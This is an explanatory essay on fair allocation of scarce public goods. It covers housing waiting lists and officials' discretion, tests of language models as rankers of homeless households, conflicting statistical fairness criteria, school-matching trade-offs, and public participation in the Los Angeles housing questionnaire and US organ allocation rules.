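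Officials can also bypass the ranking. Southwark council, in south London, makes direct offers to families in urgent need without requiring them to bid for homes. Solicitors Journal's *R (Castro Guallichico) v Southwark* reports a case brought by a mother of four, two of whom have autism and complex needs. Between January and July 2025 she fell from 19th to 30th on the list for four-bedroom homes. Over eight months the council made nine direct offers of homes that size. Seven went to applicants who had no waiting time and whom officers had given "enhanced priority".

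The council had published no criteria for enhanced priority. In July 2026 the High Court called this undesirable but lawful, because a lack of detail does not by itself make a scheme unlawful and the council's statutory duty to inform applicants covers only general information. The court also found that the council had followed its own internal procedure, which let a senior officer raise a case's priority according to urgency. It rejected the claim that disabled households waited longer because the claim rested on a single data point. The judge noted that equality law imposes no separate duty to collect statistics. This makes hidden disadvantage hard to prove, because applicants rarely have figures that the council has not collected.

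Courts set some limits. Shelter cites a 2017 ruling that Islington acted unlawfully by making direct offers to homeless applicants below its points threshold, because its published scheme did not mention such offers. But the remedy may come too late for the people who lost out. In Birmingham, an employee let empty homes to applicants who had no priority. In 2009, the Court of Appeal held that the tenancies were valid because there was no evidence that the tenants had done anything wrong.

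### The case for and against discretion

Discretion may help officials give places to those who would benefit most, as well as deal with unusual cases. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study of homeless services from a time when no formula decided who got what. Caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households, but those households gained more from it. This suggests that the caseworkers could recognise large benefits that a vulnerability score would miss. Like Kube and colleagues' estimates, the estimate of these gains depends on predictions that nobody can check directly.

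The case against discretion is that nobody can check a judgement if the reasons for it aren't recorded. Southwark's applicants could not tell why others had moved ahead of them. Hillingdon relied on discretion to make its residence rule fair but could not show that discretion had made it fair. Staff can also use discretion to bypass a published ranking, as they did when they placed donor lungs out of sequence.

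As a partial compromise, Allegheny County lets staff use the fallback survey outside the required cases, but they have to record why, and strict eligibility rules limit how far they can move anyone on the waiting list. Researchers could see from the records that white clients took the survey twice as often. A council could also record the reason for each direct offer and publish how many went to each group.

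### Language models as rankers

Overworked caseworkers may be tempted to ask a language model who should come first. Pokharel and colleagues tested how well models would do this, using homeless services in St. Louis. In one experiment they showed models ten pairs of households and asked which should get long-term housing with support and which should get a shelter bed. They repeated each question ten times and calculated

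$$\text{outcome score}=100\times\frac{\text{choices favouring the lower-risk household}}{\text{all choices}}.$$

A score of 0 means the model always gave the housing to the more vulnerable household. The models' choices broadly resembled those of 458 members of the public in an earlier experiment with the same pairs. But members of the public do not usually allocate housing, so this is weak evidence that a model could do a caseworker's job.

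The other experiment used real questionnaire answers from 2021 to 2024. The researchers ran the models on their own computers to keep the answers confidential. Models give unreliable results when they rank a long list directly, so the researchers had them compare two households at a time and combined the comparisons into a ranking. They used about 40% of the possible pairs, or roughly 1,980 comparisons for 100 households.

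The rankings differed considerably between runs of the same model, between models, and from those based on the VI-SPDAT and a medical frailty score. The models also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores did, and the scores were not very good at it either. This may be partly because the decisions depend on eligibility and vacancies, which do not appear in the answers. Close agreement with caseworkers would not prove that a model ranked people well, since it could copy their prejudices, as the program at St George's copied its selectors'.

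Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate two kinds of inconsistency. A model contradicts itself within a run if it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If $T$ is the number of such circles among $n$ households and $T_{\max}$ the most there could be, the coefficient of consistency is

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

Five households can form at most five circles, so a model that produces one circle has a coefficient of 0.8. To compare two runs, the researchers used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of five households disagree about two of the ten pairs, $\tau$ is $(8-2)/10=0.6$.

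A model can give consistent answers within a run but unstable rankings across runs. If it used a new random order for each run and stuck to it, its answers would never conflict within a run, but an applicant's position would change at random from one run to the next. In tests of three models on data about homeless people and emergency patients, Llama always gave the least contradictory answers within a run, Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs, and DeepSeek was often in between. Longer lists made the rankings more stable across runs but did not remove the contradictions. An applicant's place can therefore depend on how the program resolves conflicting answers.

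Newer models may be more consistent, but that would not make them fair. Pokharel and colleagues did not measure gaps between groups, and they point out that their tests can't detect bias that is perfectly consistent. A model that put every Irish Traveller at the bottom of the list, in the same order each time, would score perfectly on both measures.

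## Why fairness criteria conflict

A ranking can be perfectly consistent and still treat a group unfairly, so a public body needs a test of fairness other than consistency. Researchers have proposed many, including the six below. Each has a good moral argument behind it, but no rule can meet all six except in unusual conditions.

In the formulas, $G$ is an applicant's group and $S$ the score. $A$ is 1 for people who receive a place. $D$ is 1 for people who would come to harm without one, and $H$ is 1 for people whom the score marks as high risk. $Y$ is 1 for people who do well in the end, with or without a place.

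| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Moral reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation parity | $P(A=1\mid G)$ | Public help belongs equally to every group |
| Allocation parity at equal scores | $P(A=1\mid S=s,\,G)$ for every $s$ | People with equal claims should have equal chances |
| Outcome parity | $P(Y=1\mid G)$ | Help should make up for existing disadvantage |
| Calibration | $P(D=1\mid S=s,\,G)$ for every $s$ | A score should mean the same thing for everyone |
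| Equal error rates | $P(H=0\mid D=1,\,G)$ and $P(H=1\mid D=0,\,G)$ | People heading for the same future should get the same treatment |
| Respect for individual priority | None (this compares individuals): nobody takes a place that a higher-ranked person wanted and missed | A published ranking should bind the body that publishes it |

Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, apply several of these criteria to homeless services. They point out that a city could achieve allocation parity by housing the least vulnerable members of every group. Comparing people with equal scores is meant to prevent that, and any rule based only on the score passes this test automatically. They argue for outcome parity using a 2018 report by Los Angeles's homeless services authority, which said that Black people got housing at about the same rate as white people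 but returned to homelessness more often than any other racial group.

A person whom a system recommends for a home may not receive one. Los Angeles caseworkers have described Black clients whom the system recommended but no landlord would accept.

The argument for calibration is partly practical. If the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another, officials have a reason to treat people with that score differently depending on their group (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

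### Calibration and error rates

The best-known conflict arose over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The score's defenders replied that it was calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims can be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When these base rates differ, a high-risk rating that is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

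The same arithmetic applies to scores that allocate help. Suppose there are two groups of 100 homeless people. Without a home, 60 people in the worse-off group and 40 in the better-off group will come to harm within two years. A score marks each person as high or low risk. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers will come to harm, so the score is calibrated.

| | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
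|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 people, 48 harmed | 20 people, 16 harmed |
| Low risk | 40 people, 12 harmed | 80 people, 24 harmed |
| False negative rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 40 = 30% | 4 of 60 = 7% |

The false positive rate is the share marked as high risk among people who would not come to harm. Let $p$ be a group's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of its high scorers who come to harm. The score correctly marks a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. For each correct mark there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, and dividing these by the fraction who are not at risk gives Chouldechova's identity:

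$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% for the worse-off group and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 7% for the better-off group. If PPV is the same for both groups but $p$ differs, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups, unless the score makes no false positives or identifies none of the people at risk.

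Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version for scores with any number of values. Let $y$ be the average score, as a probability, of people who come to harm, and $x$ the average for those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $(1-p)x+py=p$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, then here

$$0.4x+0.6y=0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6x+0.4y=0.4.$$

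Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $y-x=1$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ must be 1 and $x$ must be 0, which is perfect prediction. A calibrated score can therefore treat both groups' errors alike only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a committee as much as to a program.

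In a courtroom, a false positive can put someone in jail. In housing, a false positive gives a home to a person who would have managed without one, and the more harmful error is a false negative, which denies a home to someone who needed it. The calibrated score above has a higher false negative rate for the lower-risk group, so the false negative gaps in Los Angeles could not by themselves prove that the questionnaire was biased.

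### Twenty homes and eighty high scorers

So far the score could mark any number of people as high risk. Suppose the city has only 20 homes for its 80 high scorers, so most people in danger will miss out. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) analyses rules that use a separate cutoff for each group under a fixed capacity. With two groups, lowering one cutoff means raising the other, so officials can freely choose only one of them, and that choice can generally equalise only one measure between the groups.

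These are three ways of dividing the 20 homes, with every home going to a high scorer. Each cell gives the worse-off group first.

| What the city equalises | Homes | Chance of a home for a high scorer | Share of people at risk who get no home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances at equal scores | 15 and 5 | 25% and 25% | 80% and 90% |
| Share of people at risk who get no home | 12 and 8 | 20% and 40% | 84% and 84% |
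| Receipt rates | 10 and 10 | 17% and 50% | 87% and 80% |

All three divisions use the same calibrated score, yet each fails the other two tests. Equalising the share of people missed takes three homes away from the worse-off group, because the score identifies a larger share of the people at risk in that group. A city that chose this criterion to help the worse-off group would be making a mistake.

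### Equal shares and equal outcomes

None of these divisions achieves outcome parity either. Without homes, 60% of the better-off group and 40% of the worse-off group do well. Suppose a home adds 30 percentage points to anyone's chance of doing well.

| Homes for the worse-off group | Homes for the better-off group | Success, worse-off group | Success, better-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
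| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 67 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Equal shares leave the gap unchanged. Giving all 20 homes to the worse-off group closes less than a third of it, and closing all of it would take 67 homes (0.2 / 0.3 of a home per member). With 20 homes, 106 people do well under either division, so the choice changes only which people do well.

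Jo and colleagues give the general condition. Let $b$ be a group's success rate without homes, $e$ its average treatment effect and $a$ the share of each group that gets a home. Allocation parity and outcome parity hold together only if

$$a\,(e_{\text{worse}}-e_{\text{better}})=b_{\text{better}}-b_{\text{worse}}.$$

The worse-off group has to gain more from each home, by exactly enough to make the two sides of the formula equal. Here the left side is zero and the right side is 0.2. With homes for a tenth of each group, the treatment effects would have to differ by 2, or 200 percentage points, which is impossible. The formula applies to a rule that picks people at random within each group. Choosing the people who would gain most could raise a group's success rate further, but housing a tenth of the group can never raise it by more than 10 percentage points.

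Perhaps the city should ignore groups and follow the score. Let $\pi_s$ be the chance of a home at score $s$ and $e_s$ the treatment effect at that score, assumed here to be the same in both groups. Jo and colleagues show that outcomes are then equal only if

$$\sum_s \pi_s\,e_s\,\big[P(s\mid \text{worse})-P(s\mid \text{better})\big]=b_{\text{better}}-b_{\text{worse}}.$$

The bracket is the difference between the two groups in the share of people with score $s$. A rule based on the score can favour the worse-off group only through this difference. In the example, high scorers have a 25% chance of a home and make up 60% of one group and 20% of the other, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.03. Using a perfectly calibrated score therefore reduces the 20-point gap by 3 points, leaving success rates of 0.445 and 0.615. Although the score measures the gap in risk correctly, the city still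 doesn't have enough help to remove it.

Jo and colleagues prove that a score combining baseline risk with treatment effects can narrow the gap at least as much as a score of baseline risk alone, and sometimes more, though the most vulnerable people may then no longer be ranked first.

They also prove that, once a rule accounts for risk and treatment effects, adding group status can narrow the gap at least as far as adding every other fact about the applicants. Those other facts overlap between groups, so a rule that reaches the worse-off group through high scores also reaches high scorers in the better-off group. A rule that uses group status can send all 20 homes to the worse-off group, which cuts the gap to 14 points instead of 17. Full parity is possible if housing everyone in the worse-off group would raise its success rate at least to the other group's starting level. The example meets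 this condition because 0.3 is more than 0.2, but the result assumes that the city has enough homes.

Reserving all 20 homes for the worse-off group gives each high scorer in that group a one-in-three chance of a home and equally endangered people in the other group no chance. With 67 homes, the rule also violates individual priority. The worse-off group has only 60 high scorers, so 7 homes go to its low scorers while 20 high scorers in the better-off group get nothing. American law now largely prohibits reserving homes by race.

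### Two measures of the same allocation

Outcome parity compares how people end up, which depends heavily on where they started. Another approach compares how much each group benefited from the services. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, show that two sensible ways of measuring this benefit can give opposite answers about the same allocation.

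Let $u$ be the chance that a household stays out of the homeless system with the service it received, $u^{\min}$ its chance with the service that suits it worst, and $u^{\max}$ its chance with the best. Improvement is $u-u^{\min}$, and regret is $u^{\max}-u$. For any household they add up to $u^{\max}-u^{\min}$, the amount at stake. If $\Delta$ means group 1's average minus group 0's, then

$$\Delta(\text{improvement})+\Delta(\text{regret})=\Delta(\text{amount at stake}).$$

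Both differences can be zero only if the two groups have the same average amount at stake. Suppose single adults have 7 percentage points at stake and receive 5 of them, while families have 4 at stake and receive 3.5. Families could complain that the system favours single adults, who improved more. But single adults could complain too, because they fell 2 points short of the result from their best service, while families fell only half a point short.

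Mashiat and colleagues found this pattern in records of 3,375 households that received transitional housing, a short-term rent subsidy or a shelter bed, using predictions from the study by Kube and colleagues. Households without children had about 7 points at stake and those with children about 4. The real allocation favoured households without children by 1.3 points when measured by improvement, but favoured households with children by 1.6 points when measured by regret. Black men did better than white men by 2 points on improvement and worse by 0.9 points on regret. These differences are small, and any errors in the predictions would affect them. But the equation holds for any data, so better predictions would remove the conflict only if the groups turned out to have equal amounts at stake.

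Criteria that compare gains as ratios can also disagree with those that compare differences. In one of the simulations, a random allocation raised one group's average chance of success from 20% with the worst service to 30%, and the other's from 40% to 51%. The second group gained more in percentage points but less relative to its starting point.

Mashiat and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters. Comparing people's outcomes with those they would have had under the least helpful service suits a programme meant to do some good for everyone. Regret suits a programme that promises each household the service that fits it best, though scarcity will often make that promise impossible to keep.

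### Individual priority and efficiency

A city with identical flats and a single list can respect every applicant's priority by working down the list. School places are harder to allocate, because families want different schools and each school may rank children differently, for instance by distance or siblings. Respecting priorities can then conflict with efficiency, the condition that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

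The economist Alvin Roth gave an example in 1982, retold here with names. Ana ranks first at Ash School but prefers Birch, and Ben ranks first at Birch but prefers Ash. Cleo also wants Ash, where she ranks below Ana and above Ben. The only assignment that respects all the rankings sends Ana to Ash, Ben to Birch and Cleo to a third school. Ana and Ben would both gain by swapping, and Cleo would stay where she is. But Ben would then have a place at Ash that Cleo wanted and had a better claim to. Economists call Cleo's complaint justified envy.

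An obvious compromise is to tolerate small violations. Hamdan (2026), in *Very Justified Envy*, counts a complaint only if the person ranks more than $k$ places above the one who got the place. With $n$ applicants, some cases remain in which no efficient assignment avoids such complaints unless

$$k\ge n-2.$$

With 100 applicants, any rule that guarantees efficiency must sometimes give a flat to a household ranked at least 98 places below one that gets nothing, when the largest possible gap is 99. The proof uses two flats, P and Q, and three households that each prefer the flat for which they rank lower. Households 1 and 2 prefer P, for which they rank 100th and 99th, but they rank first and second for Q. Household 3 prefers Q, for which it ranks 100th, but it ranks first for P. Every efficient assignment leaves one of the three without a flat, and that household outranks one of the winners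 by 98 or 99 places for the flat that winner received.

This is a worst case, and Hamdan's simulations are more encouraging. They matched 100 people to 100 places, with random preferences and random rankings at each place. Deferred acceptance, the standard method for respecting priorities, gave 21 people their first choice. A modified version lets a later applicant displace someone only by ranking more than $k$ positions higher. With $k$ at 25, it gave 38 people their first choice but produced 47 priority violations, which averaged 11 ranks. With no displacement, 63 people got their first choice and 112 violations occurred.

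These gains depend on people listing their true preferences, but Hamdan proves that people can sometimes do better under the modified method by misstating them. Real families also tend to want the same few schools. If everyone had the same preferences, nobody could gain from a swap, and tolerating violations would achieve nothing.

Other compromises have the same limit. The criterion in *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026) would permit a swap like Ana and Ben's, because no improvement on the original assignment could help Cleo without hurting someone else. It forbids violating the priority of a child who could have gained but didn't, which still rules out full efficiency in some cases. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) starts from an efficient method in which people choose places in turn, and examines which order causes the least justified envy. When everyone has the same preferences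 and each place holds one person, the best order is the one that disagrees least with the rankings at the different places.

### Whether differing base rates are the whole problem

The theorem about calibration applies only when groups have different base rates, but arguments about scores mostly concern groups whose circumstances differ. Sometimes the recorded difference is wrong, as it can be with jail bookings, and the public body should then correct the target before considering the theorem.

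Equal base rates would not remove the other conflicts. The improvement and regret criteria conflict whenever groups have different amounts at stake, even if they start from the same level. The conflict between priority and efficiency doesn't involve groups.

### Approximate fairness

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that exact equality is unnecessary. They used five real datasets on subjects such as exams, loans, health and work, and looked for lists of people with roughly equal false negative rates, false positive rates and PPV across groups. Of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, only three had no solution at any list length. They suggest that a margin of 5 percentage points is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes enough when they differ by up to 20.

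Base rates near 50% make this easier. For a Ukrainian German-language exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, no list worked. For commuting times in New York, base rates differed between racial groups by up to 21 percentage points but were closer to 50%, and lists containing up to 55% of people worked.

This is consistent with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version, in which smaller margins require base rates closer to equal or prediction closer to perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) also shows that the impossibility weakens gradually as the requirements loosen. Bell and colleagues have shown that the margins people might accept are often wide enough for the criteria to be met together.

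But Bell and colleagues' search used known outcomes to pick people. A score that uses only what officials know beforehand may not be able to produce the same list. Bell and colleagues say the next problem is finding models that can.

They also report that short lists make approximate fairness easier, because a calibrated score is more often right about the people at the very top. But scarcity also makes absolute gaps in error rates look small, as it does with gaps in receipt rates. Suppose the city in the example had only 10 homes and gave high scorers equal chances. Among people at risk, 90% in the worse-off group and 95% in the better-off group would get no home. The false positive rates would be 4% and 1%, and PPV would be 80% for both. The rule would pass every test that allowed a 5-point gap, yet a person at risk in the worse-off group would be twice as likely to get a home as one in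 the better-off group.

### More homes

More supply reduces the conflict over who goes without. Once everyone has a home, receipt rates are equal and nobody loses a place to someone with a weaker claim. However, more supply may not equalise outcomes. The table extends the example to larger numbers of homes.

| Homes | Gap in success if the city follows the score | Smallest gap if it can also use group status |
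|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 points | 14 points |
| 67 | 10 points | 0 |
| 80 | 8 points | 0 |
| 200 | 20 points | 20 points |

If the city follows the score, the gap shrinks until all 80 high scorers have homes. Further homes go to low scorers, two thirds of whom are in the better-off group, so the gap grows again, returning to 20 points once everyone is housed. More homes therefore reduce harm in both groups without bringing parity. Closing the gap for good would require something that helps the worse-off group more than the other, such as treatment for illnesses that are more common in it. Jo and colleagues leave this out of their model because they assume policymakers can change who gets a service but not how well it works.

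### Objections to the criteria themselves

Some critics would say that several of these criteria don't describe fairness, so it doesn't matter if they conflict. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The example gives this view some support.

Error rates can differ between groups even when nobody is treated worse because of their group. When the city gave all high scorers a 25% chance, two people with the same score had the same chance whatever their group. The city still missed 80% of the worse-off group's cases and 90% of the better-off group's, because more of the better-off group's cases were hard to recognise. That might be a reason to look for better questions, but not to take homes from the worse-off group until the rates match.

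Calibration can be too easy to satisfy. A score that gave everyone their group's average risk, 60% in the worse-off group and 40% in the better-off group, would be perfectly calibrated. But a city that followed it would give all 20 homes to the worse-off group without considering which of its members were in danger. A calibrated score can also predict the wrong outcome. The American health software predicted spending rather than health needs, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients.

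A different weakness of outcome parity is that a city can move towards it by making people worse off. If homes harmed nobody, leaving 20 of them empty instead of giving them to the better-off group would narrow the gap, but six more people would come to harm. A sensible version of outcome parity would forbid wasting places. Allocation parity is easier to defend for goods everyone could use equally well, such as a place at a popular school, than for emergency housing, where people's needs differ greatly.

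These objections weaken the case for treating any of the measures as a strict requirement, but the measures are still useful as warnings. A large gap between groups in receipt rates or in people missed gives a public body a reason to check its questions, its target and its eligibility rules, even if some gap turns out to be justified.

A stricter alternative drops group averages and requires that similar people get similar treatment. That avoids the objection about individuals, but someone still has to decide who counts as similar. Two people may have the same risk of harm while one would gain far more from a home. If the city has only one home left, it has to decide whether that difference matters.

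## Who is consulted and what influence they have

Officials, doctors and statisticians usually choose between these fairness criteria, and between targets, weights and cutoffs. The people the score will rank can take part in several ways, which give them very different amounts of power.

| Form | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn about a rule and prepare for it | Ofqual's announcement, a week before results, of when schools could appeal |
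| Public comment | Object to a published proposal | The US lung score in 2026 |
| Advisory board | Discuss drafts and recommend changes | The US Lung Transplantation Committee, whose members include transplant recipients |
| Seat on the deciding committee | Vote, usually as a minority | Patient members of the US organ network's board |
| Veto | Block a rule that everyone else wants | The wording of questions in Los Angeles, which needed the community board's agreement |

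When people are consulted matters as much as how they are consulted. People who join after officials have decided what the score is for can improve its questions but can't change its purpose. The best evidence that participants had influence is a change they asked for that appears in the final rule but not in the draft.

### The Los Angeles advisory board

The rebuilding of the VI-SPDAT questionnaire in Los Angeles is unusually well documented. In December 2018 a committee on Black homelessness asked for research into whether the questionnaire treated Black people unfairly. Funders, a research institute and the city's homeless services authority turned this request into three research goals and chose a university team to pursue them.

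In August 2020 the team emailed applications for a community advisory board to 57 people found through public meetings, existing advisory groups, service providers and personal nominations. It received 47 applications and picked 21 people, 20 of whom served. One member co-chaired the board with a researcher. CESTTRR reports that 73% of members had been homeless, 59% provided homeless services and 32% worked for public agencies. Many had more than one of these backgrounds. About a third were Black, close to the Black share of the county's homeless population.

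The board first met in October 2020. In June 2021 the statisticians asked it what the score should predict and set out the strengths and weaknesses of each option. The board and a separate planning group of officials and funders chose adverse events, such as hospital visits, jail and death. But every option came from records the county already kept, so the board could not choose a harm that leaves no record, such as an untreated illness or an unreported assault.

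That summer, members spent five 90-minute sessions marking questions that were unclear, intrusive or likely to bring back trauma. The researchers also interviewed about 30 clients and providers. One client said of the old form, "I don't think I was aware that it was an assessment."

Using their program, the statisticians had meanwhile found that nine questions were enough. The board and the planning group thought this was too few and said that important subjects were missing, so the team restored ten questions, making 19. The two groups clearly had influence, but the designers gave up little by agreeing, because the extra questions hardly changed the score's accuracy or its racial gaps.

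In November 2021 board members rewrote the questions they disliked. The researchers compiled the versions, members voted for their favourites in an online survey, and the team tested the winning versions with them in role play. Revisions continued until the board and the researchers agreed. The new form includes a statement that applicants will not be punished for answering yes to some of the sensitive questions, and a prompt for the interviewer to ask whether they need a break.

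The board also worked on how case managers should conduct the interview. In the spring of 2022, the researchers watched members who were service providers practise it on members who had been homeless. Under the resulting instructions, case managers should wait until they have built some trust with a client and find a private room if they can.

Eighteen case managers from nine agencies then tried the form on 36 of their own clients. After seeing the results, the community partners asked for more Black, transgender and older clients. Thirteen more people took part in the spring of 2023, for a total of 49. Of these, 98% were comfortable with the process. Of the 30 who remembered taking the VI-SPDAT, 55% thought the new form was better. These answers may be slightly too positive, since each client received $60 and was reporting on an interview with their own case manager.

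One question, about housing for people with HIV, still confused clients. After the trial had ended, the board wrote a longer introduction explaining that the question implied no judgement.

### What the board did not control

The planning group had about 15 members from the homeless services authority, the county's mental health department, charities and foundations. It helped set the agenda by deciding that the team should start with the form for single adults and by asking for an analysis of possible cutoffs. The statisticians chose how to measure accuracy and racial bias, but they showed both groups the results.

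The cutoff could matter more than the wording of any question. The team suggested giving priority for permanent supportive housing to people with 17 points or more, about 5% of those assessed, without barring anyone with a lower score. At lower cutoffs, the improvements in accuracy and racial fairness began to shrink. Black clients made up 45% of people who met the proposed cutoff, but 51% of those who had entered this kind of housing between 2016 and 2018. Decisions made after scoring, which the board did not control, had therefore raised their share.

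CESTTRR left the supply of homes and the decision to adopt the new form to the authorities, and warned that fair ranking does not guarantee fair allocation. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authority's policy now includes a revised version of the questionnaire, but also describes the old one as still in use. One policymaker interviewed for the paper said that when a politician calls about a particular client, "we have to do it", whatever the client's score.

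### Ten years of argument over kidneys

The United States took about a decade to rewrite its rules for allocating donor kidneys. David Robinson describes the process in *Voices in the Code* (2022), a book about how the public can take part in designing algorithms. In the early 2000s the national organ network, OPTN, ranked adults mainly by waiting time. Some kidneys that could have lasted for decades went to people unlikely to live that long, while some young patients needed another transplant because the kidneys they received soon failed. In 2004 OPTN began looking for a rule that would produce more years of life from the same kidneys.

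At a public forum in Dallas in 2007, it presented its main early proposal, a score called "life years from transplant". This was a patient's predicted survival with a new kidney minus their predicted survival on dialysis. For example, a woman of 25 who would live 15 years on dialysis and 35 with a transplant would gain 20 years. She would rank far above a man of 60 who would live 6 years on dialysis and 13 with a transplant, because he would gain only 7. Britain's liver score also subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one, but its five-year limit favours older patients instead.

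Patients and doctors objected that the kidney proposal discriminated by age. A man who had looked after himself through years of illness could lose his place because of his age. The proposal's supporters could answer that everyone starts out young, and that a person who needs a kidney at 25 has lived less than one who needs it at 60. Simulations showed both sides roughly how many transplants each age group would gain or lose, but could not settle which argument was right.

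OPTN gave up on ranking all patients by life years. In 2011 it suggested giving the best fifth of kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival, and offering most of the others first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The age-matching proposal raised problems under federal age discrimination law, and OPTN dropped it too.

The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20% of adults with the longest expected survival have priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. Age still affects the survival estimate, along with diabetes, time on dialysis and previous transplants, but it no longer threatens an older patient's place in the queue for most kidneys. Waiting time remains important for the other kidneys, and it now counts from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list later. This helped patients whose doctors had referred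 them late, a group that was disproportionately Black.

The final rule differed from the first proposal in the way objectors wanted. It is hard to tell how much the hearings contributed, because the law against age discrimination also favoured this change. The debate was mostly about people already on the waiting list, and patients whose doctors never referred them had no obvious way to take part.

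### The emergency change to the lung score

OPTN normally asks for public comments before its board votes. Minutes from late 2024, for example, show directors reviewing that summer's comments to prepare for a December vote (OPTN, 2024). But the board voted before asking for comments on the recent change to the lung score, which gave more weight to distance.

In October 2025 the board asked its Lung Transplantation Committee for a way to reduce the number of lungs that staff placed outside the ranked order. On November 7 the committee's chair, Matthew Hartwig, told the board that giving distance more weight could simplify the work but risked more deaths on the waiting list, according to OPTN (2025). The board wanted a proposal by November 20.

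Minutes of the committee's November 17 meeting (OPTN, 2025) show that all 12 members who voted wanted to watch the trend in out-of-sequence placements for longer before making any change. These placements had already been falling for two months, and the board had approved other measures to speed up placement that were not yet in force. Simulations also suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and very short patients. A patient representative, worried about harm, asked for a monitoring period before any change became permanent. An official from the federal agency that oversees OPTN replied that out-of-sequence placement had affected one organ in five the year before and about 90% of patients waiting.

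The vice chair then asked which option members would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the version that gave distance 15% of the points, and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted that version by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

Patient groups are right that the committee unanimously opposed the change. The board went ahead anyway, but it adopted the option the committee had named as its second choice. By naming one, the committee steered the board away from options it thought more harmful, but it may also have made the board more comfortable about going ahead.

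The board hoped that shorter trips and simpler lists would keep staff to the ranking. In the simulations, the chosen version cut the typical distance by about 100 nautical miles and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Directors knew that compliance had improved, but they reasonably asked whether it would last once staff no longer felt watched. However, a representative of the national transplant registry had warned the committee that the change could worsen compliance, because hospitals might look for lungs outside the ranking to make up for the access that short patients and those with blood type O had lost.

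The board also relied on its ability to correct mistakes. The federal official had told the committee that results would be available in about two months. This may be true of travel distances, but it is optimistic for deaths. If 30 patients normally die on the list in two months, the number would often vary by five or six through chance alone, so nobody could detect a policy that caused three extra deaths.

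In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation, a charity for lung patients, wrote to OPTN with the support of 17 other groups. It asked when the public could comment, when the change would start and why the board had not followed the committee's advice (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). It also argued that the modelling showed harm to patients on the waiting list. This overstates the results, because the simulated rise in deaths under the chosen version was small and within the margin of error. However, the modelling was hurried and could not rule out a larger effect.

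The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that OPTN acknowledged the letter but did not answer it, so the charity sent it again in April through a formal complaints channel. The new score took effect on May 7. Public comment was open by May 21 and closed on July 3.

More than five months passed between the emergency vote and the day the rule took effect, so the board had time to hold the comment period, which lasted about six weeks, before then. Staff presumably needed some of those months to reprogram the system, but that does not explain why patients could comment only once the new score was in use.

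Nearly 350 people had sent comments through a template on the charity's website by the last days of the comment period. The comments on OPTN's page repeat the same paragraphs, including a complaint that the board had broken with "decades of protocol". The complaint is exaggerated, because OPTN had also used an emergency action in November 2017, when it replaced local areas with a 250-mile circle around the donor hospital (Lease 2021, *Changes in Lung Allocation*).

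Identical paragraphs show how many people object but add no new arguments. The personal passages can be more useful. Laurie Conley of Washington State wrote that she had waited two years, partly because she needed small lungs, and that people like her would now wait longer. The simulations had shown the same risk for short patients.

ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplant professionals, also objected. In the passage quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, it said a major change needs rigorous evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy works, and concluded that the board had not met this standard.

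When comments closed, the board had not yet voted on making the change permanent. Under the board's resolution, the emergency rule expires after twelve months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after public comment. This gives the comments more influence, because the old weights return if the board does nothing. But the board that will judge the objections already approved the change by 30 votes to 2.

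### Liver patients in Britain

British patient groups took part in an official review of the liver score when it was seven years old. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven organisations asked for independent experts to check the formula, for the health service to publish what patients had told the review, and for patients to sit on the committee that monitors the scheme. In April 2025, 103 people signed the response during the week it was open for signature.

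The response included accounts from transplant patients, which gave information missing from survival data. One 39-year-old patient had waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Under a score based only on survival, such a patient counts as doing well because they are still alive.
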